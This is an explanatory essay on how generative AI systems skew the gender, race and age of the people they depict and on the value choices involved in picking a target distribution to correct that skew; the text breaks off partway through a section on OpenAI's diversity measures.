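# Value choices in correcting the demographics of what generative AI produces

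## Why generative models produce some people more often than others

Generative AI systems produce text, images, video or sound in response to a written request, or prompt. Many prompts mention a person but say very little about them. Someone who types "a doctor" into an image generator has not specified the doctor's gender, skin tone or age, but a realistic picture has to show all three, so the system fills them in. A written story can leave more unsaid, though the doctor will usually still need a name and a pronoun. A prompt is underspecified when it mentions a person without stating some characteristic that the output will show or imply.

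A single picture is little evidence of how often an image generator produces different kinds of people, because generators usually start from random noise and give a different picture each time for the same prompt. Running a prompt such as "a doctor" several hundred times and counting the people in the results gives a measure of the system's default distribution for that prompt, which might be 70% men and almost nobody over fifty. Developers, users and deployers (the organisations that build a developer's model into their own products) can all change this distribution. Any deliberate step to change it is a correction, and whoever takes that step is making a choice about who should appear.

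### The world, the data, the model and the product

People who argue about whether a model's default is biased often switch between four demographic mixes. Engineers are a useful example because researchers have measured several of these mixes for the profession.

Women held 16% of engineering jobs in the United States in 2023, according to the government workforce statistics that Gupta and Brown (2026) used as a benchmark in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) sampled pictures with the word "engineer" in the caption from LAION, the public web collection of captioned pictures from which early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion learned. Women appeared in 25% of them. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion for engineers, only about 10% of the results were women. The training pictures therefore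 had a larger share of women than the American profession, and the model's output had a smaller share than either, so in this case the model was not simply reflecting reality or its data.

Stable Diffusion in that experiment was close to a raw model. Most customers use a finished product, in which the developer has tuned the model further and added other software around it. For example, when OpenAI ran its image model DALL-E 3 inside ChatGPT, the chatbot turned the user's request into its own prompt for the image model. The default distribution of such a product depends on this added software as well as on the model.

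### How the mixes come apart

The imbalance starts with who gets photographed and whose photographs reach the web. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, ran automatic detectors over a collection of some 400 million captioned images and labelled about 200 million people by apparent gender and ethnicity. Roughly 42% were men and 35% women, with the rest mixed or unclear. White people made up about 28% of the total, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the people were shown too unclearly for the classifier to assign an ethnicity. The captions also differed by group. In images whose captions contained words about crime, men appeared 57% more often than their overall share would predict, people who looked Middle Eastern 206% more often, and white people 22% less often.

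Girrbach and colleagues compared the share of women in training images with the share in Stable Diffusion's output, matching the two by word across more than two thousand words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner". A straight line accounted for about 64% of the variation between words. This figure measures how closely the model's skews track those in the data from one word to the next. It doesn't show whether the model exaggerates them, because a straight line could fit just as well if the model made every skew larger. The same test for ethnicity was inconclusive because too few of the words occurred alongside people who were not white.

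Captions add another distortion because the people who write them mention what strikes them as unusual. In Seshadri and colleagues' sample, captions stated the mechanic's gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 200 of them women. At those rates, 136 of the women and 240 of the men would have captions that state their gender, leaving 64 women and 560 men whose captions don't. Women would be 20% of all the pictures but about 10% of those whose captions resemble a prompt that doesn't specify gender. Real captions for engineers show the same pattern, with women making up 40% of the pictures whose captions state a gender and 10% of the rest.

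This changes what "the model exaggerates" means. Seshadri and colleagues measured exaggeration, which the field calls bias amplification, as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women among the generated images and T the percentage among the training images. For engineers that gives 40 − 25, or 15 points. If T counts only captions that leave gender out, it drops to 10 and the amplification disappears. Across 62 occupations the average fell from 12.57 points to 8.66 with gendered captions removed, and to 4.35 when the researchers also picked captions worded like their prompts. (They left out occupations where the lean switched direction between data and output, so the averages say nothing about those.) A user who types "an engineer" sees one woman in ten either way. What the result shifts is the explanation, from the learning process towards the habits of caption writers.

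Race probably works similarly. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, suggest that captions seldom mention when the people pictured are white because whiteness is treated as the default. If so, captions that say only "person" mostly accompany pictures of white people. They also found that an aesthetic filter used to select training images disproportionately kept those whose captions mention women, so filtering can shift the data again before training.

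Some exaggeration remains after these adjustments. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, describe it as distribution sharpening, in which the network settles on the most probable kind of person for a word and under-produces the others. Comparisons with the American workforce fit this only in part. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that image models almost always enlarge the majority in occupations where most workers are men. Where most workers are women, Flux models more often enlarge the majority and Stable Diffusion models more often shrink it. Gupta and Brown, who generated 8,000 images with four successive versions of Stable Diffusion, found that some majorities were reversed. Women are 82% of American social workers but were only 22% of those that one version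 drew. Sharpening would increase an 82% majority, so either the training pictures of social workers already showed mostly men, which the study did not examine, or the model also has a general tendency to draw men. Newer versions did not steadily improve. The male share across all occupations was 77.0% in the first version, then 77.3%, 81.0% and 70.1%.

Tuning after the main training changes the demographic mix again. Developers often use a reward model for this, a second network that scores images and is often trained on people's choices between pictures. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested how pursuing higher scores changes the people shown. They searched for random noise that would produce, say, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor", which names no race, and then adjusted the noise in small steps to raise the reward model's score.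 With the reward model ImageReward, 76% of the images that began with a non-white subject ended with one whom a classifier labelled white. With another, HPS, the figure was 89%. Images that began with a white subject overwhelmingly stayed that way. The experiment altered individual images on three fast open models and retrained nothing, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how far any company's product has moved. The preferences probably start with the human raters. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces leanings by gender and ethnicity from datasets of human choices into the reward models trained on them.

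Making an image model faster can also change its gender skew. *DefaultShift* (2026) compared four accelerated models with their slower originals on 32 occupation prompts, and reports that skew rose in one, stayed essentially the same in two and fell slightly in the fourth. Developers now disclose little about their training data, so for most commercial systems outsiders cannot retrace any of these steps and can only count who appears in the outputs.

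### An audit of two commercial systems

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, measured the apparent demographics of people generated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The study, published in February, used four prompts that most people would treat as interchangeable: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Balestri ran each prompt 400 times on each model at default settings, producing 3,200 images in all. Software estimated the apparent gender, race and age of the main face in every image.

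| Share of women, by prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |
| All four prompts | 29.4% | 93.7% |

The two products lean in opposite directions on gender, and using a near-synonym in the prompt was enough to change GPT Image 1.5's output from almost no women to a clear majority of women. The software classed 96.9% of the GPT images and 95.9% of the Gemini images as white, and it labelled no one in Gemini's 1,600 images Black or Asian. The average apparent age was 31.7 for GPT and 26.5 for Gemini, and children and old people seldom appeared.

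Measuring skin tone needed more care because warm lighting darkens skin in a picture. Balestri first evened out the contrast and corrected the colour cast, using the brightest part of the background as the reference for white. A mask then removed the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. The program grouped the remaining pixels by colour, averaged the largest groups and matched the result to the nearest shade on three published scales: Monk (ten shades), PERLA (eleven) and Fitzpatrick (six types, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to sun). About nine in ten GPT images fell into the two lightest Fitzpatrick types. Gemini's range was wider. For the prompt "a person", most of its images fell into the third type and a further 17.5% into the fourth, even though the race classifier labelled nearly all of Gemini's people white. Auditing Gemini by race will therefore show less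 variety than auditing it by skin tone.

The figures are estimates by software that analyses faces and recognises only two genders. Balestri acknowledges that make-up may have shifted the skin measurements. The four prompts named no job or place, so they provide little evidence about requests that do. The audit also examined only what the two products generated, so it cannot identify which stage produced a skew. The study suggests that Google over-corrected an earlier male default, which is plausible but a conjecture.

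OpenAI has since replaced the audited model twice, first with the version in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and then with ChatGPT Images 2.5. Later tests of newer systems still find stereotyped defaults. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge rate images from 0 to 5 for how closely they matched a recorded stereotype that the prompt had not mentioned. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16. These averages are not general rates, because the researchers chose the 1,831 scenes from a set of 4,705 for the stereotyped lean that another model, Qwen-Image, already showed in them. A default can also persist when the prompt contradicts it. In the scenes where Qwen-Image's lean was strongest, the model followed 97% of requests that agreed with the stereotype and 54% of requests that went against it. When asked for "a woman mover helping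 with relocation", it drew a man in every sample.

By 2023, researchers had documented similar patterns in Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E models. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) covers 36 papers on the subject. Thirty-two of them dealt with gender, mostly in occupations, and only six covered genders other than male and female.

### What kind of harm this is

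Researchers distinguish allocational harm, which concerns who receives a job, a loan or some other benefit, from representational harm, which concerns how a group is depicted or whether it appears at all. A bank that refuses a loan because of an applicant's race does allocational harm to an identifiable person. An image generator that draws nearly every "person" as white denies nobody a benefit, so the complaint against it is representational: its output repeats a stereotype, or treats one group as the normal case and leaves others out. This harm is harder to identify than a refused loan because no single picture of a male engineer is false or insulting. The wrong, if there is one, lies in the pattern across all the pictures, which hardly any user sees.

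The two kinds of harm can connect. Wan and colleagues give the example of police using a skewed generator to sketch a suspect, which could contribute to a false conviction. The connection can also develop more slowly, as images change people's beliefs and people act on them. Smith and colleagues point to user studies in which images changed people's estimates of how common a group really is.

An experiment from October 2026 comes closer to measuring an effect on how people are treated, although it concerns looks. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues asked 570 American adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Some participants saw AI-generated faces on some of the profiles, while a comparison group saw photographs of real people in their place. Everyone also rated the same twelve real candidates. Participants who had seen the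 generated faces would have advanced these twelve to an interview 72.5% of the time, against 77.4% in the comparison group, and trusted them slightly less. The researchers had picked generated faces that earlier raters found especially attractive, but the two sets of faces also differed in ethnic make-up, so the study cannot show which difference lowered the ratings. The result is evidence that generated faces can affect how real people are judged, but the experiment did not test whether a skewed mix of genders or skin tones reduces anyone's chance of an interview.

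Some people will consider the skew wrong even if no such harm is ever found, and others will want evidence of harm first. A developer has to release something in the meantime, and leaving the default alone is also a decision about who appears. Changing it carries risks too. In 2024, Google paused Gemini's images of people after an attempt to widen their range went wrong. Anyone who does intervene needs a target distribution, the mix that the correction aims for, and workforce statistics and training data are not enough to determine what it should be. They must also decide which characteristics to change, at which stage between the training data and the finished picture, and for which requests. Someone has to be accountable for the result, because these decisions affect users and the people depicted, most of whom had no part in making them.

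## Four mixes a correction can aim at

Calling a default distribution biased means that it differs from the one the system ought to produce, so bias cannot be measured until someone names that target. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, define bias as deviation from a desired distribution, which may be an equal split or the real-world one. They note that computer scientists usually count any departure from equal shares of men and women as bias, whereas psychologists regard a model that matches the real world as accurate.

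Their tests of five language models from the Llama and Qwen families show how much depends on the choice. The researchers took professions from American labour statistics and compared pairs of sentences such as "my brother started a career as a nurse" and "my sister started a career as a nurse". From how improbable each version was under the model, they calculated a male and a female share for the profession. They scored the distance between that split and the desired one as

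D = ½ Σ q ln(q / p)

where p is the model's share for a gender, q is the desired share, and the sum runs over the two genders. D is zero when the two splits match. For a profession that is 90% male, a model that splits evenly scores 0 against an equal target and 0.184 against the real one. Averaged over the test professions, none of the five models scored above 0.002 against equal shares, but all of them scored between 0.116 and 0.123 against the labour statistics. Nobody had altered the models between the two comparisons. Their developers could truthfully describe them as free of gender bias or as clearly biased.

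The method may partly explain the near-perfect parity. The two sentences in a pair differ by a single word, so their scores can be close even for a model that nearly always picks one gender when it writes freely. Gadhia (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the open language model OLMo 3 write stories from prompts that gave a person's occupation and education but not their gender. Its characters were women more often than American labour-force figures would predict, except in heavily male-dominated jobs. This finding also depends on the target. If 30% of the workers in a job are women and 40% of a model's characters are, the model over-represents women compared with the labour figures but under-represents them compared with an equal split.

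### Proportional, uniform, compensatory and user-set targets

A proportional target copies the measured make-up of a real population, called the reference population. In *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) used such targets to compare ten language models with official job statistics from France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. They call this a descriptive comparison, as distinct from a comparison with a normative ideal.

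A uniform target gives every category an equal share, whatever the statistics show. Smith and colleagues surveyed research on image generators and found both kinds of target, but no single definition of fairness. The size of an equal share depends on how the categories are drawn. With four racial groups, each gets 25%, but if a developer splits one group in two, each share falls to 20%.

A compensatory target deliberately gives a group more than its share of the reference population because it has been under-represented. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026) treats sewing machine operators as relatively balanced already, so a model should treat all groups alike when a user asks whether to boost anyone's representation in that job. For university and college teachers, it considers an effort to raise some groups' share justified, and describes this as a move from formal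 symmetry to substantive justice. No major image generator seems to have declared a compensatory target. The nearest published case is in *Who Defines Fairness?*, where Nizam and Davis (2026) asked for 80% Black people in high-status jobs to test how far their system could push a model. They state that this was not a fairness goal.

A uniform target can have a compensatory effect. Showing women as half of all CEOs, for example, gives them a larger share of the job than they hold in reality. The two targets differ for nurses, most of whom are women. A uniform target would cut women's share of the nurses shown to 50%, while a target meant to compensate women for their underrepresentation in senior jobs would give no reason to change how nurses are shown.

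The fourth kind of target comes from the user, or from what the developer knows about the user. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, built a training method that steers an image model towards whatever distribution its operator specifies. They demonstrated it by balancing gender and race while setting age to 75% young and 25% old, reasoning that absolute equality might not always be ideal. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, also leave the choice open. Their measure is the largest deviation across a set of population groups, including combinations such as older Black women, and users can adapt it to their requirements.

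### How Adobe's Firefly chose a mix

Adobe based its target on the population of the user's country. In *Building with everyone is just building better*, the company acknowledged that early versions of its image generator Firefly reinforced stereotypes for prompts such as "CEO" and "doctor". In 2023 it explained its remedy to the American business programme Marketplace, whose *Solutions to AI image bias raise their own ethical questions* reported that Firefly chose the skin tone of any person it drew at random, based on an estimate of the mix in the user's country. Gender also followed the national population. Alexandru Costin, Adobe's vice president for generative AI, said the aim was to "represent fairly the population".

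An Adobe employee gave a matching account to a customer on Adobe Community, the company's user forum, in October 2023. The employee said Firefly used the location in the user's profile to show people with ethnicities similar to those of the region, unless the prompt named an ethnicity. Slides from Adobe (2024) list "customized debiasing strategies for different regions" among its measures. Another contributor to the forum, an experienced user who was not on Adobe's staff, thought the company had had three options: make everyone look the same, put people from many places into every image, or show people who resemble those living near the user.

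Firefly's target in 2023 was therefore both location-fitted and proportional, and its reference population was the whole country, whatever job the image showed. Marketplace pointed out that under this target about 14% of Firefly's American doctors should be Black, which matches the Black share of the population but is more than double the 6% among real American doctors. Women are about half of almost every country's population, so for gender the same target gives nearly equal shares of men and women in every job, which is close to what a uniform target would have produced.

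### Measuring the distance: women among CEOs

Nizam and Davis score the gap between output and target with what they call alignment error:

E = Σ (p − q)²

Here p is the observed share of a category, q is its target share, and the sum runs over all categories. Lower is better, and zero is a perfect match. With only two categories, any excess in one is an equal shortfall in the other, so the formula reduces to 2(p − q)².

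Suppose an image generator shows women in 21% of its pictures of "a CEO". Against a target of equal shares, p − q for women is −0.29 and the error is 0.168, with women under-represented. A developer who prefers a proportional target needs to know what share of real CEOs are women. One familiar reference population is the Fortune 500, the 500 largest American companies by revenue, where the share was close to 10% in 2023 and 2024. A 10% target gives an error of 0.024, with women over-represented. Lake (2026), in *Women run a record 11% of Fortune 500 companies in 2026*, counts 55 women, and a target of 11% lowers the error to 0.020.

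Fortune 500 companies have 500 chief executives, while the United States has about 1.8 million. Women made up 33.0% of that larger group in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The error against that figure is 0.029, and the same pictures again under-represent women.

Other reasonable choices give different shares of women. Hinchliffe (2026), in *A record 34 women now run Fortune Global 500 companies*, reports that women run 6.8% of the world's 500 largest companies. Data USA's *Chief executives & legislators*, which combines the two occupations, puts women at 29.6% in the United States in 2024. *Employed full time*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, FRED, lists 198,000 women among full-time salaried chief executives in 2000. FRED's total for that year is 1,063,000, so women were 18.6%.

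| Target for "a CEO" | Women in target | Error at 21% women | Women in the output are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.168 | under-represented |
| All US chief executives, 2025 | 33.0% | 0.029 | under-represented |
| US chief executives and legislators, 2024 | 29.6% | 0.015 | under-represented |
| Full-time salaried US chief executives, 2000 | 18.6% | 0.001 | over-represented |
| Fortune 500, 2026 | 11% | 0.020 | over-represented |
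| Fortune Global 500, 2026 | 6.8% | 0.040 | over-represented |

Squaring removes the sign, so a developer cannot tell from the error alone whether the generator should show more women or fewer. Against the 33% target, a generator that showed 45% women would score 0.029, the same as one that showed 21%. Anyone who publishes an alignment error should also publish the shares.

The table also shows that "the real world" can mean several different targets. Five of its six rows are accurate counts of real people, but the pictures contain too many women compared with some of these counts and too few compared with others. Someone has to decide which people count as CEOs, because a user who types the word may mean the head of a multinational or the head of a firm with twenty staff, and the prompt doesn't show which. Someone also has to choose a place. The Global 500 has fewer women at the top than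 the Fortune 500 partly because it includes companies from countries where fewer women reach such jobs, though Hinchliffe points out that companies also have to be larger to make the global list. PayPal, the smallest company on that list, is 139th on the American one.

The year of the data also matters. Women ran 7.4% of Fortune 500 companies in 2020, so a system matched to that figure would be out of date by 2026. The shift is larger over a longer period, with women's share of full-time salaried chief executives rising from 18.6% in 2000 to about 35% in 2024, when 791,000 of the 1,213,000 were men, according to FRED. A developer who used the 2000 figure would find almost no error in the example and so no reason to correct it.

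### Steering image generators to a declared target

Nizam and Davis built a system that makes the user state the target before it generates any images. The user can ask for equal shares, for national or worldwide statistics, or for percentages of their own. For a prompt such as "doctor", the language model GPT-4o then looks for demographic figures and returns them with its sources and a confidence score. The system writes one version of the prompt for each group and divides the batch of images among the versions according to the target. It records the figures so that an auditor can later compare the images with the user's request.

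In the paper's illustration, GPT-4o returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other for doctors. A uniform target would give each group 25%. The researchers also tried a target halfway between these two mixes, which here is roughly 40%, 22%, 15% and 22%. The language model has a lot of influence here because it supplies both the categories and the numbers. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that its figures may be wrong or biased.

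The researchers tested 36 prompts, 30 of which named occupations of high, middling or low prestige. The other six were descriptions such as "a friendly person" and "a person suspected of a crime". The system had no reliable population figures for these, so it used a uniform target across the six Fitzpatrick skin types. The researchers rejected arrest records as a target because they partly reflect how the police work. Someone could make a similar objection to labour statistics, which partly reflect how employers hire. Before correction, pictures of crime suspects leaned towards darker skin and pictures of smiling people towards lighter skin. With the uniform target, each skin type's share of the pictures for the crime prompts was within two percentage points of one-sixth.

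The main experiment used Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion, to generate 50 images per occupation prompt in each condition. Type II, the second-lightest skin type, made up 69% of the people in high-status jobs before correction and 27% under the uniform target. The two darkest types rose from under 2% to 30%. The researchers repeated the uniform test on three other models and calculated the alignment error over light, medium and dark skin-tone groups.

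| Model | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

The correction clearly worked in the intended direction on all four models, which are older than the products in Balestri's audit. The exact values are less certain. If 69% of the people in high-status jobs had Type II skin and under 2% had the two darkest types, the formula gives an error of at least 0.22, but the paper reports 0.179 for that group. Also, the uniform target for occupations set equal shares for racial groups, but the error measures distance from equal shares of skin tones. Because people of one race vary in skin tone, a batch could meet the racial target without having equal shares of skin tones.

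Chance adds to the error too. A generator with exactly equal odds of drawing light, medium or dark skin would still have an average error of about 0.013 in batches of 50 images, because small samples are uneven. Smith and colleagues criticise most studies in the field for treating any gap above zero as unfair and setting no tolerance for noise.

A comparison with earlier methods shows why the missing sign matters. EntiGen, which adds wording about diversity to the prompt, scored 0.305 on high-status jobs, worse than the uncorrected model's 0.179. EntiGen had reversed the model's lean towards light skin, and 78% of the people it produced had dark skin, but the scores alone don't show whether the lean had reversed or grown stronger. Nizam and Davis think a prompt that asks for dark skin has a stronger effect because captions seldom mention light skin.

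Because users set the targets, they can also use the system to exclude people. When the researchers set a target of 80% Black people in high-status jobs, 43 of the 50 resulting faces had the darkest skin type. The system would apply a target of 100% white faces in the same way, and Nizam and Davis accept that people with exclusionary preferences could use it. They claim only that it makes the choice of target visible and open to challenge.

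### Training language models towards equality or the workforce

Shrestha and Srinivasan then retrained some of their language models, aiming some copies at equal shares of women and men, and others at the real shares in American labour statistics. They used 225 professions: 90 in which women were at most 30% of workers, 90 in which they were at least 70%, and 45 that were close to balanced. They trained the models on some of these professions and measured the result on others.

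Equal shares were a much easier target than the real workforce mix. In three models of the older BERT type, which fill in missing words, training removed more than 98% of the deviation from equal shares. For the workforce target, the best all-round version of the method removed between 60% and 67%. The researchers retrained two Llama models only toward the workforce figures, because both were already almost at equal shares. The deviation fell by 54% in one and 57% in the other. In the balanced professions it rose slightly but stayed very small.

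The gap between the two targets probably reflects how much a model has to learn. A single rule, half men and half women, covers every profession, including those missing from the training set. To match the workforce, a model must learn a different share for each job, and for an unfamiliar job it can only infer the share from what it has learned elsewhere. A developer who wants proportional outputs therefore takes on more work and can expect a less accurate match, at least with this method. The researchers tested it on short template sentences, not on free writing.

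Shrestha and Srinivasan see a use for real-world targets where factual accuracy matters, such as in fact-checking and health advice. They also warn that workforce figures often reflect systemic inequalities, which a model trained on those figures may preserve. Their data cover two genders in one country. They want anyone who adopts a real-world target to justify it case by case.

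## Can a correction be value-neutral?

A developer who doesn't want to defend a target case by case may look for a correction that takes no side. Whether one exists depends on what "neutral" means. Most of the philosophy on neutrality concerns governments, and asks whether a state can avoid favouring one view of what makes a life worth living over others. Gaus, in *Liberal Neutrality*, complains that most political philosophers know whether they are for or against neutrality but are confused about what it is. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, think the abstract questions also apply to private AI developers.

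### Neutral procedures, reasons and effects

A procedure is neutral if it applies one rule to everyone, such as showing each group in proportion to its share of the workforce or showing each group equally often.

A justification is neutral if it doesn't depend on a contested view of the good. Patten (2012), in a paper also titled *Liberal Neutrality*, shows why a neutral justification may not be enough to make a policy neutral. Suppose legislators give one church official status because they expect it to make the state more respected, and have no opinion on whether its teachings are true. The policy favours one religion even though their reason for it doesn't. Similarly, a company might produce pictures of mostly white people because it expects those pictures to sell. Few people would call the pictures neutral, even though the company has made no judgement about whose life is worth more.

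A correction is neutral in effect if it leaves no group better or worse off. Shares add up to 100%, so a correction cannot raise one group's share without lowering another's. But a smaller share may not leave a group worse off. To decide whether men lose anything that matters when they fall from 86% of the pictures to 79%, we need a baseline for how often they should have appeared.

A neutral procedure can have unequal effects. Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, discuss COMPAS, a program that many American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its scores were almost as predictive for black men as for white men, but it wrongly flagged many more black defendants as likely to reoffend. Recorded reoffending differed between the groups, partly because of how the police work. Edenberg and Wood point out that where such differences exist, equal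 outcomes for groups require treating their members differently.

### The argument against neutrality

The case against a value-neutral correction has four steps:

1. Every output fills in traits that the prompt left open.
2. A mix of people is biased or unbiased only in relation to a target.
3. The facts alone do not pick the target.
4. Correcting the mix and declining to correct it therefore both rest on a value judgement.

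Each step has a plausible objection, and some of the objections are also policies that a developer could adopt.

### Leaving the trait out

A realistic picture of a face has to show some skin tone and some apparent age. An image generator could avoid this by drawing silhouettes or people seen from behind, but someone who asks for a doctor rarely wants that. Leaving out demographics works better in text. A story can call its hero "the doctor" throughout, and it can't over-represent any gender if none of its characters has one.

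In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) tested how language models handle this freedom. They gave six models the start of a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three sentences about what happened when it arrived. They chose animals because earlier research had found stronger gender bias in stories about animals than in stories about people, and because they suspected that developers had not tuned their models for this case.

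The team varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. They ran each combination 50 times, producing 23,800 stories. Software picked out the pronouns that referred to the animal. For comparison, they had 1,327 stories that volunteers had written from a nearly identical opening. The last column below is calculated from the others.

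| Writer | No gender given | Male | Female | Female share where gender is given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
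| Human volunteers | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

In more than half of the stories, the models either called the animal "it" or kept repeating its name. When they gave it a gender, they nearly always made it male, with 9,673 male characters and 513 female ones. Just over half of the female characters were cats, and eight of the 3,400 stories about bears had a female bear.

The volunteers wrote only about the river, so the fairest comparison uses only the models' river stories. In those, 65.6% of the animals had no gender, 31.6% were male and 2.8% were female. Compared with the volunteers, the models wrote about a fifth fewer male characters and about four-fifths fewer female ones. The volunteers were readers of The Pudding, a data-journalism outlet, and were not a representative sample of human writers.

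Finkley and colleagues conclude that relying on neutral language can make bias worse, because it hides the imbalance and nearly erases female characters. But avoiding gender doesn't by itself explain the lack of female characters. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often, yet when it did assign one, its share of female characters was close to the volunteers'. Mistral Medium avoided gender second most often and produced almost no female characters. The study also doesn't establish that developers trained the models to avoid gender. Walsh calls this a hypothesis in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), because researchers can only test these largely proprietary models from the outside.

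The first step of the argument is too strong, since text can leave a trait unspecified. But a developer who prefers this must still decide how often to do it and which genders should appear in the remaining stories. The researchers recommend spreading genders more equally across characters, with ambiguity as one option.

### Biased compared with what?

Edenberg and Wood draw on the philosophers Danks and London, who define "bias" as any deviation from a standard. This definition makes the second step of the argument trivially true. That step also fits the tools researchers have built to correct image generators. Nizam and Davis reviewed earlier tools, including one that appends fixed phrases about diversity to a prompt and another that learns from reference photographs of different groups. They found that each corrected outputs toward a fixed but unstated idea of fairness, which was therefore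 hard to inspect or dispute.

Edenberg and Wood worry that this definition lets a company dismiss its critics as demanding the impossible. If every deviation from any standard counts as bias, no system can be free of it. But people who complain about biased AI usually mean prejudice or injustice.

One of their examples also seems to show that people can recognise bias without a target. In 2022 the photo app Lensa began turning users' selfies into stylised portraits. It gave an Asian woman who reported on the app topless and sexualised pictures of herself, but portrayed her male colleagues as astronauts and warriors. People can object to her portraits without a target distribution because the problem is how they depict a person. But a complaint about how often a group appears still requires some idea of how often it should appear.

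The example does count against a careless reading of the second step, in which any target is as good as any other. Edenberg and Wood appeal to the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that some convictions, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, are so firm that a theory of justice has to fit them. A developer can accept that bias is relative to a target and still reject some targets as unjust.

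### Copying the data or reporting the facts

Prisma Labs, the company behind Lensa, answered its critics on its website by explaining that the underlying model, Stable Diffusion, had learned from unfiltered internet content and so reflected human biases. Edenberg and Wood reply that training on unfiltered content was a deliberate choice with predictable results. Prisma also chose to build its product on that model.

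Copying the data also requires a choice. In the web pictures of engineers that Seshadri and colleagues sampled, women made up 25% of the total but only 10% of those whose captions didn't mention gender. A developer who wants to copy the data faithfully could defend either figure.

Facts alone cannot guide a system that learns from examples, as Gabbrielle Johnson explains in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), so ignoring the training data and reporting the facts about the world would not avoid a value judgement either. A finite set of examples is always compatible with more than one conclusion about new cases, so engineers need assumptions about which patterns will continue and which similarities matter. Johnson argues that social and political values help to justify the assumptions they choose. She also argues that because any generalisation may be wrong, someone has to decide how much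 error to accept, and that depends on the consequences of an error. A program that detects people can be less accurate if it only switches on the office lights than if it steers a car.

In *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), Sterkenburg finds some of this reasoning too hasty. Engineers often prefer one learning method to another because it is better at finding the truth, and that reason isn't political just because learning methods need assumptions. He still accepts Johnson's conclusion, because turning such reasons into a working algorithm brings in other value judgements.

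Both philosophers are mainly interested in algorithms that predict or classify, where there is usually a right answer, such as whether a defendant reoffends. An underspecified prompt often has no right answer. If a user types "a doctor" without anyone in mind, there is no fact about that doctor's gender. A developer can use statistics about doctors in general, but someone has to choose the reference population, and women's share of chief executives ranged from 6.8% to 33.0% across the populations compared earlier. Someone also has to decide that the picture should match a population at all.

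### Treating every category alike

If every category gets the same share, the developer doesn't have to choose a population to match. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), a study of demographic bias in image generators, compared its results with equal shares of three gender categories and seven ethnic ones. The paper describes this as a simple reference that follows earlier work, and leaves open what a fair distribution would be. The developer still has to choose the categories, and the number of categories determines the size of each share.

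Treating people "alike" can mean two different things. If a developer gives every real doctor the same chance of serving as the model for a picture, the pictures will match the demographics of the profession, which is a proportional target. If the developer gives every group the same chance instead, the groups will appear equally often, which is a uniform target. Both procedures apply one rule to everyone, so a commitment to neutral procedure is not enough to choose between them. The developer has to judge whether equality between individuals or between groups matters more in a picture of a doctor.

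### How OpenAI measured progress

A developer's choice of measure can favor equal shares even when the developer disclaims any target. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) compares the company's new image generator, 4o image generation, with DALL-E 3 on underspecified prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". OpenAI wrote that its data "doesn't suggest there's a single 'correct' or ideal balance" of characteristics such as gender or race.

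OpenAI reported two main measures. One was the proportion of prompts that gave any variety across 20 attempts, for example at least one woman among 19 men. The other was Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly people are spread across categories. On a scale from 0 to 1 its formula is

H = −Σ p log p / log k

where p is each category's share, k is the number of categories and the sum runs over all of them. It is 0 if everyone falls into one category and 1 if all the shares are equal. These were the results for pictures of individuals:

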